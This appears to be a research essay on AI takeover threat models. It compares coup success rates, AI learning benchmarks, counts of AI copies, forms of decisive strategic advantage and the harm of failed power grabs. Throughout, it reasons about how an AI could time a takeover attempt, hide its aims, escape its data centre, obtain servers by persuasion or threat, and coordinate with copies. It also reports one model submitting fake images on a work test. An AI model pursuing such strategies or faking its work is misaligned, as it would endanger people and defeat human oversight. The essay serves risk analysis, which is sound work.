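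Asking why the success rates differ between classes is more useful than averaging them, because we would have no good reason to believe the average. For example, a position inside the state seems to help a great deal, so an AI with such a position should worry us more than one without it, even if we can't estimate either one's chance of success.

### Could an AI also choose its moment?

One could argue against the sceptics that selection is no reason to lower the rates, because an AI could also wait for a promising moment. The relevant figure would then be the success rate of attempts that somebody chose to make. This argument is reasonable if the AI is able to wait, a good moment eventually comes, and the AI judges its chances at least as well as human plotters do.

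An AI that expected its operators to replace it soon would have to act quickly. If it had nothing to lose, Zhu's inequality implies that it should act on almost any chance of success, and such attempts would fail more often than human coups. Waiting would also risk discovery if the AI were being watched. With a 5% chance of discovery each month, its plan would have only a 29% chance of staying hidden for two years. For an AI in that position, the success rates that include plots are a better guide than the 50% rate for open attempts.

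Good opportunities to seize power may also be rare. Zhu's figures show 245 successful coups in more than 11,000 years of government across all countries, so the average government had about a 2% chance of falling to a coup in any year. Many officers who wanted power must have waited their whole careers without seeing a good opportunity. A 50% success rate for coups therefore doesn't mean that an AI wanting power would have a 50% chance of ever getting it.

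The number of AI systems matters too. Suppose 100 different systems wanted power and had the same true chance of success, but each made its own error in estimating that chance. The first to act would probably be one that had greatly overestimated it, much as the people most willing to sue tend to bring weaker cases. Copies of a single system would be less prone to this, since they would tend to make the same errors.

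## Is a new situation as new to an AI as to a human first-timer?

An AI attempting its first coup would have read about hundreds of earlier ones, whereas a human plotter usually knows of a few. But reading doesn't replace practice, and the human would have spent decades dealing with people. Test results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI systems can now master some unfamiliar problems faster than most people, provided they get quick, clear feedback at each step. They do less well when success depends on people's judgement or reactions, as it would in a coup.

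### What an AI has read

The Cline Center lists 1,161 coups, failed attempts and conspiracies. Newspapers mentioned most of them, and some are also described in memoirs, trial records and histories. Edward Luttwak even wrote a manual, *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968). AI companies train their models on this kind of text. An officer could read it all too, but few would have the time or know enough languages.

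Wide reading should help an AI most with judging the odds. Suppose half of all coups succeed. An officer who estimates that rate from the five coups he remembers will typically be off by about 22 percentage points, while an estimate from 500 coups would typically be off by about two. Many plotters seem to overestimate their chances, so an AI that knew the whole record might avoid attempts that a human would make.

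Reading can sometimes help with carrying out a plan as well. Hal Moore prepared for Vietnam by rereading a book about the French war there, and Pizarro asked Cortés for advice before he went to Peru. An AI might already know of dozens of similar cases without having to find the right book or adviser. But business training has done little for founders in developing countries, so advice doesn't always turn into skill.

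### What reading leaves out

Reed argues that a model that could predict every word of Robert Caro's biography of an American president would be no closer to becoming president. He also gives the example of the game Dominion. The internet is full of strategy advice for it, and Claude writes about it convincingly but doesn't play it very well. Reed says this is because training rewarded the model for advice that looks good rather than for moves that win.

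Written accounts also leave out what the participants could not put into words. One fire commander ordered his crew out of a burning house just before the floor collapsed, without knowing what was wrong. If he had written a report that evening, a reader would have learned that he left, but not how to recognise another house like it.

Successful coups are also overrepresented in the record, because successful plotters give interviews and publish memoirs, while many who fail go to prison or die. Many of the plots that Ben Hammou and colleagues found in Arabic sources and declassified documents were missing from the Cline list. A model trained mostly on English text would have seen few accounts of the plots that failed quietly, which are the ones that show what exposes a plotter.

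An AI plotter's opponents can read the same material. A ruler's head of security could ask an AI system how coups usually begin and which officers to watch. The plotter would then gain from its reading only if it used the knowledge better than its opponents did.

The human plotter's biggest advantage is probably experience with people. A 45-year-old colonel has been awake for more than 250,000 hours, and has spent many of them working out what other people want and whether they mean what they say. He may also have an innate advantage in learning the social skills needed to recruit fellow plotters. In Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suggests that people may be better than AI only at learning what matters in the human world, such as how to make social decisions, and not at learning in general.

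AI systems get some social practice, since about a billion people use them. But few of those users are conspirators, and the systems seldom get feedback on how their advice turned out. In a 2025 study, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. The debates lasted only minutes, and participants did not risk prison by agreeing, as recruits to a conspiracy might.

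### How much more data does an AI need?

If AI systems learn slowly from experience, a new situation will stay new to them for longer. Dwarkesh Patel's June 2026 essay estimated that AI needs at least thousands of times as much data as a person, and answered several objections.

One objection is that evolution had already trained the human brain for hundreds of millions of years. Patel replies that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, of which just 1–2% codes for proteins, whereas the internal settings of a leading AI model take up terabytes. He concludes that evolution can't have stored much knowledge in our genes and more likely found a good way of learning. That seems right, but a good way of learning might include strong assumptions about objects, faces and motives, which would not need much space in the genome.

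Another objection is that larger models learn more from the same data, so size could close the gap. Patel answers this with a formula that researchers use to predict how well a language model will do:

L = E + A / N<sup>α</sup> + B / D<sup>β</sup>

Here L is the model's error when it predicts text, N is its size (the number of adjustable settings), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. An infinitely large model would eliminate the middle term but not the last one. If developers had already chosen the best balance of size and data for their computing budget, an infinitely large model could reach the same error with less data by a factor of

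(1 + β/α)<sup>1/β</sup>.

With the values DeepMind researchers published in 2022 (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), this comes to about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. A tenfold reduction would be small compared with a gap of thousands.

A commenter on the essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast objected that predicting text is an odd basis for the comparison, since people are far worse at it than models. The commenter suggested asking instead how fast a trained model learns something new while it works, such as a language from a description it is given. Another reader pointed out that a small drop in prediction error might bring a large increase in useful ability.

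The first reader's measure is more relevant to takeover. An AI attempting a coup would already have finished its training, however wasteful, so its success would depend on how much it could learn from events as they unfolded.

Some prominent researchers share Patel's doubts about how AI learns. Transformer reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and David Silver, who led DeepMind's research on learning by trial and error, have each started a company to find a better method and raised more than $1 billion for it.

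### Where every step can be checked

Mathematics gives the fastest and clearest feedback of any field in which AI has done new work. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. Alpöge guided the approach, but said Claude was far ahead of him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

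Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so the AI had no successful example to copy. An AI can therefore succeed at something new to everyone. But this one had an exact statement to prove and a checker that could reject a wrong step at once, and a failed attempt used only computing time.

*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026) describes how quickly this ability grew. In 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By the autumn of 2026 a leading model had taken 88 hours to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without being able to do these things.

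Both points are relevant to takeover. An AI that wanted power would already know what main problem it had to solve, but a plotter also has to work out which smaller problems matter, such as whether to win over the air force or seize the television station first.

Unfamiliar games put an AI closer to the position of a human first-timer. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and what the goal is before they can plan. ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried it on about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It set the human standard for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished.

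ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than this on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its best score was 99.9%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores of those two earlier models as 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

The scores may not be strictly comparable, because the human standard became easier to beat. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the test originally compared players with the second-best human, so one unlucky early choice could spoil a player's score. The easier standard is unlikely to explain most of such a large jump.

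Astra's score also depended on what it could remember. It reached at most 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra run its own programs, which the human players could not do. In one maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and for guards on patrol, and checked its predictions against what happened. Astra built a working simulation of a game it had never seen, although Reed doubted that an AI could simulate the practice it lacked.

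If anything, the test should favour people. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that people bring useful assumptions even to supposedly abstract puzzles. Astra's result is therefore strong evidence that a trained model can learn a small new environment from less experience than a typical person needs.

The games are still much simpler than politics. Their rules never change and each has a definite goal. ARC Prize itself does not regard Astra as matching people's general ability to learn. Exploring is also less risky in a game, where a wasted move loses a few points, than in a plot, where someone who sounds out the wrong general may be imprisoned the same day.

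Longer commercial games seem to be harder for AI. In November 2026, Patel still named how quickly people master new video games as one of the main ways they differ from AI. In a debate Patel hosted that month, the researcher Ege Erdil predicted that AI would be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online games shop, by the following year (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

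### Where the verdict comes late

Forecasters get clear feedback, but they may wait months for it. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that puts the same questions about future events to AI models and to people. It uses the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over many questions. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

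In October 2025 the institute reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) and 0.101 for the best AI model, which beat the general public. It estimated that AI would match the superforecasters around the end of 2026 if the trend continued. Also in 2025, an AI system from the British company Mantic finished eighth among more than 500 entrants in a forecasting tournament.

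Feedback in the world is slow, but developers can speed it up in training by using questions whose answers came out after the model's data ends. That could help an AI judge its chances of taking power. But an AI trying to take power would also have to change events, which forecasters don't do.

Freelance work has slower and vaguer feedback, because the worker delivers a finished product and the client decides whether it is good enough. The Remote Labor Index measures how well AI does freelance work. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the index consists of 240 real projects from the freelance site Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took professionals 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

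When researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the best AI system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice GPT-6 Astra's score.

Part of the improvement up to July came from better feedback during the work. The testers added a second AI that played a demanding client, opening the files and sending back anything that did not match the brief. But AI is still a poor substitute for the real client. AI systems that did the final judging overrated GPT-5.5's work nearly threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and only someone who opened the model could have noticed.

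The index compares AI with experienced professionals, not beginners. An accountant who had never used animation software would probably fail most of the animation projects. Fable 5.2 matches or beats the professional on about two in five projects across 23 fields, so it is probably well ahead of a human first-timer in most of those fields.

Work inside an organisation also requires knowing what colleagues want. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave models some of its regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and marked their work as it would mark its staff's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, at 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six models, including the two newer ones named in its title. None met the standard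 Epoch expects of an employee.

### Where people answer back

Running a shop gives daily feedback from sales, but customers may lie or haggle. In early 2025, the company Andon Labs had AI models run a vending machine business through months of simulated time, starting with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. Its results varied, and in its worst run it finished with less than it started with.

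The results were worse in a real shop. That spring, Andon Labs and Anthropic had a newer Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, with people to restock the shelves. Claude found suppliers for unusual requests, but employees talked it into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and the business lost money.

Later in 2025 the companies tried again with better models and tools, and the shop became mostly profitable. But when they put a similar machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, reporters persuaded the AI to give its stock away, and it lost more than $1,000. The reporters were trying to trick it, as a ruler's security service would. A human shopkeeper with no experience might also have set poor prices, but would be very unlikely to give away a games console because a customer showed them a forged document.

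The AI did well in the simulated shop, where customers followed a formula, but badly in the newsroom, where people looked for its weaknesses. That difference is still informative, although these shop results are about a year old and models have improved a great deal since then.

AI has done better in one contest that depends on alliances. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and often betray one another. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league. It scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. However, it had trained on more than 40,000 recorded games that included the players' messages, the kind of record that Reed says is missing for real politics. Its success suggests that AI can negotiate when it has enough to practise on.

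An opponent who has time to study an AI can also find flaws that ordinary play never reveals. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by using a weakness that another computer program had discovered. Such Go programs had been beating world champions for years. The Go program couldn't learn from its defeats as they happened, so the same trick kept working, whereas a human champion would have noticed it after a game or two.

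### How often does an AI fail at easy things?

One serious mistake can make a coup fail, so an AI would need to be reliable as well as capable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four similar ones.

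The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average success rate fell to 85.8% when they had to answer similar questions correctly on every try. Pictures caused 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

The exam probably makes AI look less reliable than it usually is, because Kelly and colleagues began with questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Models also take it without tools or a chance to recover from a mistake. But even a low error rate at each step matters in a long plan, just as a small risk of betrayal from each person matters when plotters approach many people.

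People make careless errors too. Klein's fire commander chose the wrong belt for a rescue after years on the job. AI errors are harder to plan around because they turn up in tasks that look trivial. A general who knows that his deputy is bad with maps can give the maps to someone else, but he is unlikely to check whether a brilliant adviser can count mugs.

### Does success fall as feedback gets slower and more social?

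| Task | How the AI learns whether it is succeeding | Result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | A computer checks each step | Proved, with a mathematician guiding the approach | Nobody had proved it in 167 years |
| Unfamiliar small games, 2026 (ARC Prize) | The screen changes after each move | Fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels | The median member of the public who finished |
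| Forecasting, 2025 | The event happens or doesn't, often months later | Brier score of 0.101 | 0.081 for superforecasters |
| Freelance projects, 2026 (Anthropic) | A client judges the finished work | 41.3% good enough | Experienced professionals |
| Tasks at a research group, 2026 (Hong and colleagues) | Colleagues judge the finished work | 65% on average | Below the standard for employees |
| Diplomacy, 2022 | Other players keep or break their promises | Top 10% of repeat players | Online league players |
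| A real shop, early 2025 | Customers buy, haggle or deceive | Lost money | None |

AI generally does better where feedback is fast and clear, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. The results span four years in which AI improved greatly, and the worst are among the oldest. The people AI is compared with also range from members of the public to skilled professionals. If Epoch had compared AI with new recruits in their first week, the gap might have been smaller or even reversed.

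Diplomacy doesn't fit the pattern, since Cicero did well at it even though the feedback is entirely social. Neither does *Humanity's First Exam*, where the questions have clear answers and the best models still make mistakes. These exceptions suggest that feedback during training matters more than feedback during the task. Cicero could practise on thousands of recorded negotiations, and no similar collection exists for coups.

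Transformer gives a reason why training should have this effect. Much of the recent progress comes from practice on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programs and proofs. It is hard to decide what to reward when no move is clearly right, and models still struggle in those situations.

A coup has nearly all the features that make a task hard for AI. A plotter learns little until he makes his first open move, most of what he learns comes from people who may be lying, and he can't start again. None of these tests has all of those features, so we can't use them to predict how an AI would do in a coup. But they suggest that an AI could be far better than people at mathematics and still be worse than an ordinary colonel at choosing whom to trust.

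### Which sceptical claims have later results overtaken?

The proofs of 2026 showed that language models can produce correct and original ideas in mathematics. In late 2025 some sceptics still argued that the models had not produced one in any science, despite having read almost everything. The proofs do not refute a subtler version of that claim. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist interviewed by Transformer, doubts that a language model can invent truly new concepts, and compares it to a dense net that always has some holes. Ord's observation that AI answers questions better than it asks them is consistent with that doubt.

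Reed wrote in May 2026 that he had seen no compelling evidence that training by trial and error teaches models anything beyond the particular skills they practise. Astra's success at unfamiliar games is now fairly good evidence that it does, though not conclusive, because OpenAI may have trained Astra on many games of a similar style. The result also weakens the common sceptical claim that a model cannot adapt to anything new once its internal settings stop changing. Such a model can adapt within a task if its memory is good enough.

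Patel's estimate of how much data AI needs in its initial training still stands, but he now draws a different conclusion from it. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030, because computers can quickly measure the results of AI research, as they can in mathematics, and AI researchers might then find better ways of learning. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still calls today's systems worse than humans at almost everything and notes that the model that can solve a Millennium Prize problem can't do his video editor's job.

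No result has yet refuted Reed's central claim that the most consequential human activities have left no record an AI could practise on. AI scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen rapidly, even though few freelancers publish a record of every step they take. But AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on experts who create practice material for office work, so the rise may only show that they have filled in some of the missing records. To test Reed's claim, researchers would have to give an AI a long task that involves other people and has no practice material, then compare its performance with that of capable people who are also new to the task.

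## Would a dangerous AI have to outdo human planners or only match them?

A single AI that only matched a capable human planner and worked at human speed could not take over the world, because no person could do that alone. Millions of such AIs acting together might. Even one might seize a country if the government had already given it control of enough weapons, and that would be dangerous on a large scale. The danger therefore depends on how many AI systems there are and what they control, as well as on how capable each one is.

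### The case for a bar above any human

Sceptics point out that people are general intelligences too, and none of the roughly eight billion alive could conquer the world alone. People run the factories and power stations, and they can live and fight without the internet. Developers can also change or delete an AI while they are building it.

The first AIs that want power may be unable to take it. Some might try anyway, because an AI that waits could lose out to a newer one with different aims. Each failure would show people what to guard against and persuade them to spend more on safety. Later AIs would face better defences, so the bar would keep rising. The usual reply is that if one AI fails, companies will build a more capable one, but an AI would succeed only if AI systems improved faster than the defences against them.

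An AI might also lack some of the skills a takeover could require, such as strategy, persuasion, hacking, engineering and managing large organisations. If such skills were unrelated, only about eight people alive would be in the top 0.1% at three given skills, and probably nobody would be at four. But people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others, and new AI models have usually improved at many things at once. Companies also want AI that can plan, persuade and manage, so they will train it in much of what a takeover requires. Leaders don't need every skill themselves, either. Cortés, for example, relied on a shipbuilder for the boats he used against Tenochtitlan.

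Finally, any takeover plan would probably include steps whose results nobody can calculate in advance. An AI would have to experiment, which takes time and risks discovery. It could avoid this if it learned fast enough to master the world within moments of leaving its data centre, which Reed thinks unlikely. If an AI did need to learn that fast, the first bar would be the right one.

Not every sceptic sets the bar so high. In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly and efficiently, and not just having a large set of slowly learned skills. Bouchard put the chance of such an AI before the end of 2032 at well below one in 1,000, but made this estimate before GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person. An AI that learned as efficiently as people would only equal them. Someone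 can therefore think that dangerous AI is far away and still accept the second bar, that an AI would be dangerous once it matched capable human planners.

### Could large numbers be enough?

The best-known argument that AIs no cleverer than people could win comes from Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained one can use the same computers to run a great many copies. In Karnofsky's example, training takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations, and each copy needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. The company could therefore run copies for a total of

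10<sup>30</sup> / 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds,

which is about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, or more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves.

Karnofsky assumes that the copies want to overthrow humanity and work together, and asks only whether they could succeed. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. The copies would need computers that people couldn't switch off, which they might get by persuading or threatening people into renting servers for them. He expects them to mostly avoid isolated, hopeless attacks and wait until they could win together, as rebels do before a revolution.

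More recent estimates also run into the millions. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) compares the amount of text OpenAI's models produce in a day with the amount needed to do one person's daily work. It estimates that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million, but only for tasks that AI can already do. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* (2026), the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) at once with the best models, or billions with efficient open models.

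That is fewer agents using the best models than one company runs in Karnofsky's example, and rival companies own the chips. The agents would include different systems that might not share any aims.

It's also unclear how much the numbers would help. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* questions whether anyone could manage hundreds of millions of new workers who arrived within about a year, though it finds Karnofsky's conclusion plausible even without such numbers. Epoch AI similarly argues that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining work could limit what millions of automated researchers achieve. Copies could easily divide some parts of a plot, such as searching software for security holes, but not others, such as winning over a particular general, where a million copies would be little better than one.

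*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) argues that people owe most of their power to society rather than to their own intelligence. The Manhattan Project still needed its huge workforce after the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann joined, so we should not expect one AI that is slightly cleverer than a person to outdo a whole society. This is a good argument against the danger of a lone AI, but a weaker one against the danger of Karnofsky's copies, which would be numerous enough to form their own society.

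Grace also doubts that intelligence brings much power. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Power also depends on money, allies and a reputation for honesty, which people may not grant to an AI. If she is right, even an AI that met the first bar might fail.

### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

AI systems have a decisive strategic advantage if their attempt to take control would succeed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of this advantage in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), and only one requires a single AI that could defeat everyone else.

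| Kind of advantage | What AI systems would have to do | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries to take over, without help from other AIs | Keeping the rest of the world strong compared with any one AI |
| Coordination | Several AIs agree to take over together | Relying less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and stopping them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Many AIs seek power at about the same time, without an agreement | Hardest to prevent, because cutting off communication isn't enough |
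| Long-term correlation | Many AIs seek power over a longer period, without an agreement | Dealing with each case before the next one |

Carlsmith counts copies as one AI if they share an origin and the same goals for the world. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would therefore have a unilateral advantage if they could win, even though each was no better than a person. Systems from rival companies would have to coordinate.

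The last two kinds don't require a joint plan. One AI might escape from a company and spread across server farms in one country, while another did the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. People might regain full control between the two escapes if they came six months apart, but might not if they came within days of each other. A war or natural disaster could prompt many AIs to act at once by making success more likely for all of them.

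Correlation among AI systems supports the third bar, under which an AI could be dangerous while less able than human planners. If AI systems already did much of the world's work, many ordinary ones could together cause a disaster that none of them could have planned. But Carlsmith mostly discusses superhuman AI, so his categories show only that weaker systems could be dangerous in principle. One commenter objected that people could also lose control gradually, without any AI first gaining a decisive advantage.

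Carlsmith suggests that some groups of people may already have this kind of advantage, at least within individual countries. Most armies could overthrow their governments if all their members agreed to, but successful coups are rare, partly because soldiers are loyal and partly because they want different things and can't be sure of one another. We don't know how far either reason would apply to AI systems.

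### Nobody has ever controlled all of humanity

The human record is a poor guide to an AI's chances of taking over the world, because a coup leader inherits a working state and its staff, while the world has no central government for an AI to seize. Nobody has ever controlled all of humanity, so the base rate for doing so is zero.

Success in one country doesn't imply success in all of them. If a plotter had to stage a separate coup in each of the nine states with nuclear weapons, with a 50% chance every time, all nine would succeed only about once in 500 tries. The real odds might be better, because each captured state would provide money and troops for the next attempt, or worse, because the remaining states would be on their guard.

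However, a base rate of zero is weak evidence when hardly anyone has seriously tried. If ten people had tried to take over the world, each with an independent 20% chance of success, there would be about an 11% chance that all ten failed. Conditions also change. The base rate for Europeans conquering American empires was zero until Cortés did it.

AI systems might not need to take over an existing workforce if they could supply their own. The AI copies Karnofsky describes could work as engineers, accountants and planners, though they would need robots or human allies for physical work. If governments had already handed much of their work to AI, an AI could also take over working institutions, much as a coup leader does.

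No one has ever taken over the world, which is strong evidence against a lone AI of human ability doing so. It is much weaker evidence against such an AI being dangerous on a large scale. Seizing one nuclear-armed state would be dangerous enough, and people have seized individual states hundreds of times.

### How much would repeated attempts help?

Even if each attempt would probably fail, AI systems might get many attempts. Suppose each one has a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

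1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%.

This assumes that the attempts are independent. If defenders learn enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance of success, a 5% chance on the first attempt falls to 2.5% on the second and 1.25% on the third. The chance of at least one success is then about 10% over 20 attempts, which is hardly better than over five.

| If the first attempt has a 5% chance and | Chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds |
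|---|---|
| each new attempt has a chance one tenth higher than the last | 96% |
| the chance stays the same | 64% |
| each failure lowers the next chance by a tenth | 36% |
| each failure halves the next chance | 10% |
| all 20 attempts succeed or fail together | 5% |

The last row could apply to copies that all try the same plan. If the plan relies on a security flaw that a certain program doesn't have, every copy will fail for the same reason.

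The chance would stay near 5% if people didn't notice the failures, misunderstood them or kept them secret. It wouldn't fall much either if different AI systems used different methods, because blocking one method wouldn't block the next. It could rise if new AI systems improved faster than defences did.

The chance would fall quickly if people caught the AI, worked out what it had done and fixed the weakness everywhere. Developers could also retrain or delete every copy they controlled, whereas a ruler who survives a coup can't easily replace all his officers. But this wouldn't stop copies that had escaped or a model that anyone could download.

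The human record suggests that defenders usually learn more slowly than in the halving model. Coups succeed only slightly less often in countries with many past attempts, and the success rate of nonviolent movements took roughly two decades to halve. But attackers also learned, so defenders may have learned more than these figures suggest. A failed AI takeover would probably also cause far more alarm than another failed coup.

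But people need time to learn. Carlsmith warns that one visible attempt could set off others, because AIs that expected a crackdown would have a reason to act before it came. They might also join in to share the rewards. Several attempts could then happen before people had learned anything from the first.

If defenders learn slowly, even poor planners could eventually succeed, which supports the third bar. But an AI facing defenders who learn quickly would need a good chance of succeeding in its first few attempts. The 5% starting chance is also an assumption that may not be realistic. At 0.5%, twenty independent attempts would give only about a 10% chance of at least one success.

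### When equal skill counts for more, and when for less

An AI with the same skill as a person could still think much faster. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects AI to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that a leading company would be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027. At that speed, an AI could do almost a year's thinking in a week. This would help a great deal with writing software or checking a plan, but very little when the AI had to wait for an officer to decide.

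Copying would help AIs with skills that take a long time to learn. A company can copy a trained AI exactly, but a colonel with twenty years' experience can pass on only part of what he knows. Epoch AI suggests that millions of AI workers could also share what they learned on the job. If a million copies each spent a week dealing with people, they would gain almost 20,000 years of practice in total.

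That would partly answer Reed's argument about missing practice, but only if someone found a good way to combine what the copies learned and the copies were working in the real economy, where Reed expects AI to improve. Speed, copying and shared knowledge support the second bar, because they could make a group of AIs dangerous even if no single AI was better than a person.

An AI's dependence on hardware raises the bar. A colonel in hiding needs food and somewhere to sleep, but an AI needs chips and electricity, and people still make the chips and run the power stations. Karnofsky accepts that if the AIs' aims became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few sites that hold most of the servers. An AI would therefore have to hide its aims and either keep people cooperating or replace them. A human plotter also has to hide his aims and keep people cooperating, but he doesn't face the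 problem of replacing them.

Alert defenders would raise the bar further, especially if they had AI too. Grace argues that we should compare an AI with people who use the latest AI tools, not with unaided people. A commenter on *The Problem* adds that if AIs of roughly human ability exist for several years before far more capable ones, the later AIs will face a very different world. The first AIs to match human planners would face less prepared opponents, while later ones might have to be far better than people to have the same chance.

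But the more people rely on some AIs to restrain others, the more power AIs would have if they all coordinated. Defences that people can check and operate themselves would raise the bar without adding to this risk.

### Which bar is most plausible?

An AI would plausibly have to outdo human planners if it were alone, with no copies and no position of power, in a world on guard against it. It would lack most of what successful human plotters have had, so it would need some extraordinary ability to make up for that. This requirement is hard to defend as a general rule, because people have seized states without extraordinary abilities.

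Matching human planners is more plausibly enough to make AI systems dangerous if they exist in large numbers or already control important institutions, but it would not guarantee their success. The human record shows that such ability can be enough for someone in the right position, but not that large numbers can make up for the standing and trust that most AIs would lack.

The third bar depends most on what people do. A mediocre general can overthrow a government if the troops obey him, and a mediocre AI might do the same if it commanded the weapons. For an AI without such a position, this bar applies only if it can make many attempts against defenders who learn slowly, or if many systems go wrong at about the same time.

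AI systems are also unlikely to match human planners at everything at once. An AI might become far better than people at finding security holes but remain poor at judging whom to trust. It could then be dangerous without matching a coup leader, if it found a way to gain power that depended on hacking rather than trust. Even an AI with almost no chance of gaining power could be dangerous if its failed attempts did enough harm.

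## What harm could an AI do by trying and failing?

An AI could cause great harm without any real prospect of taking over. Some of the deadliest conflicts in history began with failed bids for power, so causing great harm may take less ability than taking over. The expected harm depends on how destructive failed attempts are and how many AIs would attempt a takeover that was likely to fail. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI models often overestimate their chances of success, which makes such attempts more likely.

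### Human failures with enormous death tolls

Failed bids for power range from the harmless to the catastrophic:

| Attempt | What happened to those who tried | Usual estimate of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Taiping Rebellion, China, 1850–1864 | Held Nanjing for eleven years, then lost | 20 to 30 million |
| Army coup, Spain, July 1936 | Failed to take Madrid, but won the civil war that followed | About 500,000 |
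| Coup attempt, Indonesia, 1965 | Collapsed within about a day | 500,000 or more, nearly all in the killings that followed |
| Coup attempt, Spain, February 1981 | Surrendered the next day | None |
| Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway, 1995 | Police arrested the leaders | 14 |

Hong Xiuquan, who led the Taiping Rebellion, had repeatedly failed the Chinese civil service exams and had no experience of war or government. He came to believe that he was the younger brother of Jesus. His followers captured Nanjing in 1853, and the Qing dynasty took eleven years to retake it. Most of the victims died of hunger and disease. The death toll is uncertain because historians estimate it largely by comparing population registers from before and after the war. In a list of insurgencies, the rebellion would count as one defeat for the rebels, the same as a failed rebellion that killed 1,000 people.

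The Spanish officers who rebelled in July 1936 hoped to take over quickly. They failed in most of the largest cities, but enough of the army joined them to hold about a third of the country. The failed coup became a civil war that lasted almost three years, and the rebels eventually won it.

The plotters in Indonesia murdered six generals before the army crushed them. The army blamed the Communist Party, and over the following months soldiers and militias killed hundreds of thousands of people. A failed attempt by an AI could also do most of its damage through people's reactions, for example if one nuclear-armed state blamed another for the AI's attack on its computer systems.

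These are extreme cases, and most coup attempts kill few people or none. Wanting power and having some resources is not enough to cause a disaster. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group whose leader wanted to rule the country, had a lot of money and its own scientists, yet it killed far fewer people than it intended.

The Taiping and the Spanish rebels did so much harm because they were strong enough to keep fighting but too weak to win quickly. If the same is true of AI, failed attempts will become more destructive as AI systems improve, until the systems are good enough to win outright.

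### Weighing failures against successes

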